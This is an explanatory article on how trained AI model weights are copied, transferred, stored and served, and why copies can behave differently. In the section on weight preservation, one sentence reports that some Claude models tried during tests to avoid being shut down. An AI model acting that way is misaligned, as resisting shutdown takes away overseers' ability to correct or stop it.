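# Copying Trained AI Models: Moving Weights Between Machines, and What Carries Over Without Retraining

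## What a trained model is, and the ways to reproduce what it can do

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a description of the arithmetic that combines them with an input to produce an output. Finding good weights is expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the data, labour and computation for developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing, because computers store them in files and can copy files exactly.

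A trained model's weights can be copied as a file, so making ten copies takes only one training run. Surgeons can't pass on their skill this way, and each new surgeon needs years of instruction and practice.

An exact copy of the weights file does not guarantee the same ability, though, because part of what an AI system can do depends on other software. Often people can't get the file either, and have to reproduce the ability by a slower method. Which abilities can be copied, what does copying them take, and how much is lost?

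### Weights, loss and inference

A network with two weights can predict taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometres by one weight, *a*, multiplying the duration in minutes by the other, *b*, and adding the results. Suppose *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0, and the first training example is a ride of 4 km and 10 minutes that cost 13 euros. The network outputs 4. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (4 − 13)² = 81.

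The training program then works out how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Here the loss falls at a rate of 72 per unit of *a* and 180 per unit of *b*. The program raises each weight by its rate times a step size of one thousandth, so *a* becomes 1.072 and *b* becomes 0.18. The prediction moves to about 6.09 euros and the loss drops from 81 to about 48. The program repeats this over many rides, and if the real tariff is 2 euros per kilometre and 50 cents per minute, the weights settle close to 2 and 0.5.

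Inference means using the trained network. For a new ride of 6 km and 20 minutes, the network computes 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 22 euros, and its weights don't change. A model does not store anything from its users in its weights unless somebody trains it again. Reproducing this network on another machine requires only the weights, 2 and 0.5, and the rule for combining them, not the training rides or the training program.

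If training had used only the 13-euro ride, weights of 2 and 0.5 would fit it perfectly, but so would weights of 0.75 and 1. Two networks with these weights would give the same output for that ride, but for a ride of 10 km and 10 minutes, one would output 25 euros and the other 17.50. Matching results on a set of tests therefore don't prove that two networks compute the same thing, which is a persistent problem for anyone who rebuilds an ability instead of copying the file.

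Large networks chain many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. In an image model, the early layers might respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a list of tokens, it scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. During pre-training, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. This loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth.

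### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The developer trains the network for weeks or months on a large and varied body of text, images or other data. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes several kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Throughout both stages, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights.

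Few developers publish enough to show how these stages compare in size, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained language models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The larger model's general pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on data rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents so the model could handle longer inputs. The team then post-trained it to reason step by step before answering. On a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, everything up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the whole run comes to 2.75 million dollars. That total excludes the earlier research on smaller models that the team used to develop its training recipe.

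The difference in data is larger still. Pre-training the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts to 23.7 terabytes, at 4 bytes per token. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent as many.

The team made three kinds of model from one base model without repeating pre-training. One kind reasons at length, one gives short, direct answers, and one is for research on reinforcement learning.

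### What counts as a capability

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the things it can do and how well it does them. This definition applies to systems, which contain more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory is called the harness, or scaffold.

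The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. In a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6% at that setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

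OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also removed the oldest moves from the model's view as the record grew. With the reasoning retained and the history condensed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured an even larger gap in percentage points.

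The effect also appears outside games. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Among models listed with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is 15.6 percentage points. Holding the scaffold fixed and changing the model gives a median gap of 12.0 points. Leaderboard entries are not a controlled experiment, and repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold on different dates already differ by a median of 5.4 points, so some of the 15.6 is noise or unrecorded change. Even so, the scaffold's effect is of the same order as the model's. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models such as Opus 4.7 write a harness for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which raises the weaker model's scores on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions without changing its weights.

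One could reply that the ability was in the weights all along and a poor harness hid it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make this reply precise. They identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and count the prompts, the sampling method and even the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) as background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that skill in a badly lit room, and a model that fails under one set of conditions may likewise still have the capability. A model may also succeed without having the capability, because it has memorised the test answers.

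This fits the ARC-AGI-3 case well, where the better harness mostly stopped discarding the model's own work. It fits less well where the harness contains a worked-out method that the model would not have found. Harding and Sharadin allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold is better regarded as part of a new model. It therefore seems safest to define a capability as what a system can do with a stated model, harness, set of tasks, amount of computation and success rate. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays significantly above a baseline, even after small changes to the wording of questions and prompts. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which only training can add.

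Copying a model's weights file copies both its demonstrated capabilities and its latent ones, including any that its developer never discovered. It does not copy the harness, so an exact copy of GPT-6 Astra's weights run in the standard harness would still score around 62.7%.

### Five ways to get a second system with the same ability

Copying the weights requires the file, a description of the architecture, the tokeniser, and a machine with enough memory to run the model, but no training data or training computation. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the file is roughly 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The copy computes the same function as the original, with all the same strengths and defects. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce and lists "a file copy" as what this one requires, with no variation between parent and offspring.

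Someone who wants to add to a model's abilities can continue training from a copy of its weights. This takes new data and usually far less computation than the original run. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger's team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra training would cost about $226,000, or 8% of the cost of the first run. The result is a new model, which may have lost some of the original's abilities while gaining others.

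Another method is to move only part of the weights, or of the patterns they produce inside the network, into another model. This requires access to the insides of both models but little or no training. The difficulty is that corresponding weights may sit in different places in the two models. For example, a second taxi network might take minutes first and kilometres second, and so hold the same tariff as 0.5 and 2. Copying the original's first weight into the first place of this network sets the price of a minute at 2 euros, and the predictions go badly wrong. Models that descend from the same base have their weights in matching places, which makes the transfer easier. Unrelated models need a translation first, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* proposes that a linear mapping between the two models' internal spaces can serve as one. The result is a modified recipient, and only testing can show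 whether it has gained the skill.

Someone who has access to a model's outputs but not its file can still train a new model on those outputs, a method known as distillation. The computation required depends heavily on where the new model starts. Hintze took one of the smallest pre-trained language models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and trained a network of the same architecture from random weights on text that the parent generated. The student learned to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which is more information than an ordinary customer would get. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a single Nvidia H200 chip, it had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. This was one training run on one small model, so the exact fraction should not be given much weight. Distillation can take far less training when the student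 is already pre-trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger system. In both cases the result is a new model that resembles its parent on the kinds of material it was trained on.

The remaining way is to repeat the original training, which requires the data, the code, the full computation and people who know how to run it. Published weights are not enough. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users cannot reproduce the model from scratch. Even Qwen3-0.6B-Base would take more computation than a hobbyist could manage. A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of weights and the number of training tokens, which for 0.6 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens gives about 10²³ arithmetic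 operations. Repeating the training would produce a model of similar ability but with different individual weights, because training normally starts from random values.

Olmo 3 is one of the few models an outsider could try to retrain from scratch, since its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. The outsider could skip the experiments the team ran to choose settings, such as testing four learning rates side by side, on 256 chips each, in one stage of post-training. They would still have to repeat the full pre-training run, which took most of the 56 days.

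## How a model's weights are copied from one machine to another

Copying a model's weights is mostly ordinary file copying, though the files are very large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot released them in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face lists one user's copy as 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes.

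### What the files contain

Nearly all of those bytes are weights, stored in tensors, which are grids of numbers. One of Kimi K3's tensors, for example, has a row of 7,168 numbers for each of the roughly 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary, or about 1.15 billion weights. Every tensor has a name, such as "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight", which the loading software uses to put the numbers in the right part of the network. Without names, weights could end up in the wrong places, as they did when the taxi network's two weights were swapped.

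The 7-kilobyte configuration file gives the number of layers, the sizes of the tensors and the other facts the software needs to build an empty network before filling in the weights. The copy also needs the right tokeniser, because another model's tokeniser would give it the wrong token numbers, and it would produce nonsense even with perfect weights.

Developers split the weights of large models into several files, called shards. Kimi K3 has 96 shards, most about 17 gigabytes each. If a shard fails to download, the user can repeat that shard instead of the whole 1.56 terabytes. Several shards can also download at once, and a machine that will run only part of the model can skip the shards it doesn't need. A separate index lists which shard contains each tensor. Hugging Face lists a 23.6-megabyte index for another Kimi model, which has 64 shards.

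Kimi K3's shards are stored as safetensors files, which Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes as the standard checkpoint format on its site. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no code to execute, so a program that loads it only reads data into memory.

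Older formats were more dangerous. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, has its own format that uses pickle, Python's general tool for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Someone could therefore publish working weights with a hidden command that steals the user's passwords as soon as the user loads the model. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such instructions by default, but safetensors avoids the problem altogether. It can also be faster, because software can read the numbers directly from the file without unpacking them.

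Safetensors makes only the weights files safe. Kimi K3's download also includes several Python files, and Hugging Face's command for loading the model with its Transformers library includes "trust_remote_code=True". This setting allows code from the download to run on the user's machine. Anyone who uses that command has to trust the publisher or read the code first.

### Size and transfer time

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bytes used for each. Many models use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Moonshot states on its product site (Kimi, 2026) that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4 for its weights. At half a byte per parameter, the file should take up about 1.4 terabytes.

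The real download is 1.56 terabytes, about 11% larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the same size for Moonshot's original release, so the difference doesn't come from the user's copy. Part of it comes from the format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, bringing the total to about 1.49 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes that the configuration file excludes some parts of the model from quantisation (storage with fewer bits), including the attention layers and the image encoder, so those parts take more than 4 bits per weight.

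The transfer time is the size of the files in bits, which is 8 times their size in bytes, divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. Kimi K3's files contain about 12.5 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second would move them in about 21 minutes.

| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 1.2 GB | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights, 16-bit | 64 GB | 8.5 minutes | 51 seconds |
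| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Kimi K3, if every weight took 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes |

These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout and that the disks at both ends keep up. Even at a tenth of the slower speed, copying Kimi K3 would take about a day and a half. By comparison, training the base model of Olmo 3, which has about a ninetieth as many weights, took 47 days.

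### Checking the copy and loading it

A long download can contain errors, and the user might not notice them because a model with a few damaged weights might still run. To check for errors, the user can compare the downloaded file's checksum, a short number that a program calculates from every bit of the file, with the published one. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 checksum for each weights file. For a 4.86-gigabyte shard of a different model, for example, the checksum has 64 characters and begins "e23d53ee".

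The user runs the same calculation on the downloaded shard and compares the results. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different checksum, and the chance that a damaged file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If every shard matches, the copy is exact. A match doesn't show that the original is safe, or that it is the model its publisher claims it is.

The weights then have to move from the disk into the memory of the accelerators, the chips that run the model. Large models don't fit on one chip, so the software divides them among several. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues) describes how vLLM, a widely used inference program, loads weights. vLLM joins some tensors, rearranges them if necessary and picks out the share that each chip needs. It then converts the numbers to another format if the user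 has asked for one, and copies the result into the chip's memory. Two machines can therefore start from identical files and hold the weights in different arrangements.

Loading can take as long as a fast download. *Fast Engine Recovery*, by LMSYS, the organisation behind a rival program called SGLang, reports that SGLang took about 527 seconds to start with Ling-2.6-1T, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, on a machine with eight Nvidia H20 chips. Loading the weights from disk took 495 of those seconds. Each chip received about 120 gigabytes, so all eight together took in about 2 gigabytes per second, which isn't much faster than the 1.25 gigabytes per second of a 10-gigabit connection.

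A restarted program usually needs the same weights on the same chips, so much of this work is repeated. LMSYS describes a small background program that keeps the weights in the chips' memory when the inference program stops. A new inference program can connect to them in 0.63 seconds because the weights don't have to move. It first checks that the model, number format, chip type and software version match. Without this check, it might read the weights without an error message and still compute wrong results.

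### Copying weights during reinforcement learning

Laboratories copy weights most often while they are still training a model. In reinforcement learning, generating answers and adjusting the weights are separate jobs that suit different software. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites measurements in which specialised inference software generates answers up to 12 times faster than general training software.

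Many projects therefore train on one group of machines and generate answers on another. After each adjustment, the generating machines need the new weights, but not the optimiser state, which is the extra statistics that the training machines keep for each weight. If the generating machines' weights are too out of date, the training program learns from answers that the current model would no longer give, which can make training unstable.

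The simplest method is to broadcast the whole model. A few training machines assemble the complete tensors and send them to every generating chip, which keeps its own share and discards the rest. In many set-ups, both groups of machines wait until the transfer is over. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* measures this method on Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model whose trillion weights take up about a terabyte at one byte each. The broadcast took 53.3 seconds with 32 machines for training and 32 for generating, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, on a fast InfiniBand network.

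LMSYS reduced this to 7.2 seconds. All the training machines take part in the transfer, and each generating chip receives only the share it needs. The data goes straight into the receiving chip's memory without passing through that machine's main processor, a technique called remote direct memory access. The method uses about 32 gigabytes of extra ordinary memory for each training process.

The new method's advantage depends on the size of the model and the number of machines. For a model with 9 billion weights, both methods took about 0.7 seconds. With 30 billion weights, the new method was slower, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 2.5, because preparing the tensors took more time than the direct transfer saved.

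Hao and Hegde's team tested a similar method on a 16-bit version of Kimi K2, which takes about 2 terabytes. Sixteen machines held four complete copies of the model for generating answers, and 32 others did the training. Updating all four copies moved 7.9 terabytes in 7.53 seconds. That is about 1,049 gigabytes per second, or more than 800 times the speed of a 10-gigabit connection. The team estimates that their design would need at least about 5 seconds for this update on the same network.

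Few people have a network like that. Miahi and Belilovsky describe an earlier project that trained a model with 32 billion weights on machines in different places, linked by ordinary connections. Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. A project that had to wait for hundreds of these transfers would spend days on them.

### Sending only the weights that changed

The generating machines don't need most of a full copy. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights are bit-for-bit identical before and after a step of reinforcement learning. The training program calculates a change for nearly every weight at every step, but most of these changes are too small to alter the weight once it is rounded to 16 bits.

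The generating machines usually store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has only 128 possible values between one power of two and the next. The training machines keep a 32-bit version with much finer steps. For example, a weight of 0.019043 is close to the median size that Hugging Face cites for language models, and the next BF16 value is about 0.00012 higher. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Adding that raises the 32-bit version to 0.019046, but the nearest BF16 value is still 0.019043, so the weight on the generating machines would not change.

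The 32-bit version keeps the small updates, and they add up. If every update raised this weight by the same amount, the 32-bit version would pass the halfway point on the 21st step, and the rounded value would jump to 0.01917. In general, an update has to be larger than about 1/256 of the weight to guarantee a change in the rounded value in one step. The rounded values of large weights therefore change less often than those of small ones.

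Miahi and Belilovsky measured this over 400 training steps in five models from three families, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights each. The share of unchanged weights averaged about 99% and never fell below 98%. Their calculation from the sizes of the weights predicts only 95 to 98%, so the last few points come from observation. Hugging Face's post therefore goes too far in claiming that the arithmetic guarantees this result.

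The result also depends on the updates being small. Larger updates would change more of the rounded weights, but they made reinforcement learning unstable in these experiments, which limits their size in practice. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes larger steps, so the same saving may not be possible there. The saving would disappear if the generating machines used 32-bit weights.

The training machine compares the old and new BF16 weights and sends the positions that changed, with the new value for each. The generating machine overwrites the weights at those positions. Because it receives new values instead of differences, it doesn't have to do any addition, so rounding errors can't build up over many updates.

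Miahi and Belilovsky tried this on models with 7 billion weights, using machines that communicated over the public internet. The average update was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. At 1 gigabit per second, this cuts the transfer from almost two minutes to less than a second. Every transfer passed its checksum, so the generating machines had exactly the same BF16 weights that full copies would have given them.

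Hugging Face built a version of the method for public use. For Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that Hintze used as a parent, it cut each update from 1.2 gigabytes to between 20 and 35 megabytes. Each changed weight takes six bytes, four for its position and two for its value, so the file shrinks less than a hundredfold even if only 1% of the weights change. With 600 million weights, that 1% comes to 36 megabytes.

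In this version, the training machine uploads the changes to shared online storage, and the generating machines download them from there. The training and generating machines can be in different data centres with no direct connection. In one example from the post, an update took 9.4 seconds but interrupted the generating machine for only 1.1 seconds, because that machine kept working during the upload. A machine can use the changes only if it has the exact version they apply to. By default, every tenth upload is a full copy, and a machine that joins later downloads the latest full copy and applies the changes made since then in order.

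Larger models seem to behave the same way. Hugging Face cites a measurement by Fireworks, a company that runs models for others, in which the average update to a trillion-weight model was 20.3 gibibytes out of 1,024, or about 2%. (A gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte.) This roughly fiftyfold reduction is smaller than the one Miahi and Belilovsky achieved.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

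A company that retires a model stops running it for customers but can keep the files. The same weights can run again years later if somebody has also kept the configuration, the tokeniser and software that can use them. Storing the weights costs much less than running them. In its loading test, LMSYS kept the weights on a 3.5-terabyte drive, which is large enough to hold two copies of Kimi K3. Kimi recommends 64 or more accelerators to run Kimi K3 efficiently.

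In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that Anthropic deploys for "significant internal use" from then on. It doesn't mention experimental models that never reach that stage. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, and to store a report of the interview alongside the model's weights.

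Safety was part of the motive. According to The Decoder, some Claude models had tried during tests to avoid being shut down. Preserving the weights makes retirement reversible, and Anthropic described its commitment to preserve them as a way of not "irreversibly closing any doors".

Anthropic's page for developers, *Model deprecations*, repeats the company's commitment to preserve its models long term but doesn't currently promise access to them. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date. It explains that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in line with the number of models.

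Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives its retirement date as 5 January 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic kept the model available as an exception, partly because it was popular, but made no similar commitment for later models.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz writes that these steps go beyond anything he has seen at other AI laboratories, and argues that the main work left is finding practical ways to keep old models accessible. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they were studying. Anthropic can use a preserved file to repeat an old experiment on exactly the same weights, but outside researchers can't until the company runs the model for them or publishes the file.

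## Whether a copy behaves like the original

A matching checksum shows that two machines have the same weights. They can still give different answers to the same question, because the answer also depends on how each machine does arithmetic and on the software that passes text in and out of the model. Many of these differences are harmless, but some have made a model much less useful.

### Why identical weights can give different outputs

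Computers do most of a network's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because each result is rounded, the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

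Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A large network adds up thousands of products for almost every number it computes, and the inference software splits this work among the many cores of a chip. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do complete sums on its own, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores. Instead of one core adding 100 numbers in a row, five cores might add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the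 last digits of the result.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two different answers. A server that received exactly the same requests together would repeat its outputs exactly, but users can't control what others send. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two 2,048-by-2,048 grids of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics chip (GPU), and the results were identical to the last bit every time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that the cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results in whatever order they arrive.

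Changing the chip can also change the order, because chips differ in how many cores they have and how many numbers they multiply in one instruction, so the software divides the work differently. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change the responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny difference near the start can grow into a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer.

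The last digits usually don't matter, because one token scores well above the rest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores highest, and the model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights. It asked the model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The lab set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to 0, so the software always took the token with the highest score. The lab got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

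The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size was the cause, although a test of one prompt can't show how often answers to other prompts would diverge. The lab compared only the wording of the answers, not their quality, and both birthplaces are correct.

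Repeatable answers take longer to produce. A model with 8 billion weights took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the normal software, and 42 seconds with the fastest repeatable version, which the lab had not yet optimised heavily. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang that builds on this work.

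Small numerical differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning. Even with the newest weights, the machines that generate answers may compute slightly different probabilities from the machines that train on those answers. In one of the lab's experiments, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, but training went smoothly when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or made the two sets of calculations identical to the last bit.

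### Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Quantisation changes the weights, so a quantised model is not an exact copy. A simple 4-bit scheme replaces each weight with a whole number from −7 to 7 and stores one scaling factor for each group of weights. For a group containing 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, the scaling factor is 0.1, so that the largest weight becomes 7. Dividing the others by 0.1 gives −3.2, 1.1 and 0.4, which round to −3, 1 and 0. The software multiplies these whole numbers by 0.1 when it runs the model.

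An 8-bit version works the same way but has whole numbers from −127 to 127, so its steps are much finer.

| Original weight | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.3197 | −0.30 |
| 0.11 | 0.1102 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.0386 | 0.00 |

If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give an output of 0.53, the 8-bit weights give 0.529, and the 4-bit weights give 0.50.

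A single large weight can make this much worse. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scaling factor would have to be 1, and the other three weights would round to zero. Giving each small group of weights its own scaling factor limits how many weights a large one can affect, which is why Kimi K3's 4-bit format has a separate factor for every 32 weights.

This rounding harms large networks less than the example might suggest, partly because many small errors cancel out. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 family in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025). An 8-bit floating-point format caused practically no loss of accuracy, while well-tuned 8-bit whole numbers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3%. Storing the weights in 4 bits and keeping intermediate results at 16 bits did about as well as the 8-bit methods.

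Long reasoning gives errors more time to build up. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this on reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They found almost no loss of accuracy with 8 bits for both weights and intermediate results, or with 4 bits for the weights alone. Using fewer bits created a serious risk of lower accuracy, and the loss depended on the model and the difficulty of the task. These results come from careful quantisation methods, so a 4-bit file from the internet may not perform as well.

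Some developers publish the quantised version as the original. Kimi K3's released weights are mostly 4-bit, so keeping a copy in that format adds no further rounding.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

Software bugs can do more harm than rounding. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimised software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

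One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change to load distribution raised this to 16% in the worst hour. During this period, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

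A configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The remaining bug affected how the software picked the next token. Claude computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the program that translates code for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and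 model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic built the model and still needed weeks to find these faults, so a customer who sees only the answers has little chance of telling whether a problem comes from the model or the server.

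The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the servers other people run it on. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2 with the published model running in vLLM. The test has 4,000 requests, some of which should lead the model to write a structured command that calls a tool, such as a web search. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the vLLM version produced 218.

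Most of the problems came from how vLLM prepared the prompts. It left out the marker that signals the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued with plain text instead of answering. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a small data structure, and the code for that structure ended up in the prompt as text. vLLM also discarded usable tool calls if their labels didn't exactly match the expected format.

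After Moonshot corrected the template that arranges the prompt, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 other calls were still invalid. In some of them, the model had tried to use tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Part of the reliability that customers saw in Kimi K2 therefore came from software on Moonshot's servers that wasn't included in the download.

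Moonshot found similar gaps among outside providers, so it created a test for them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as "inconsistent across API vendors". EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to a version of the test, explains that the test sends a provider the official prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's service.

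Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks, released with Kimi K2.6. Many of the odd scores users had reported came from the wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, and Moonshot's service now enforces the right ones. After fixing that, the company still found widespread differences between its service and others. The new checks cover settings, images, tool calls and software repair, and include a long mathematics test meant to reveal quantisation losses that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot competes with the other providers, so it has an interest in showing that its service is better, but the vLLM case makes its complaint credible because the post traces the failures to particular faults and reports that fixing them raised the score.

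### Instructions and memory outside the weights

A model's output can also get worse when its weights and servers are working properly. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users again complained about declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products built around the models, and reports that the API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

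On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it respond faster. Later that month, it made a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a user had been away for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. The company had found no problem in weeks of testing, but the instruction lowered scores by 3% on one test in a later, broader set. By 20 April, Anthropic had restored the higher default effort, fixed the bug and removed the instruction.

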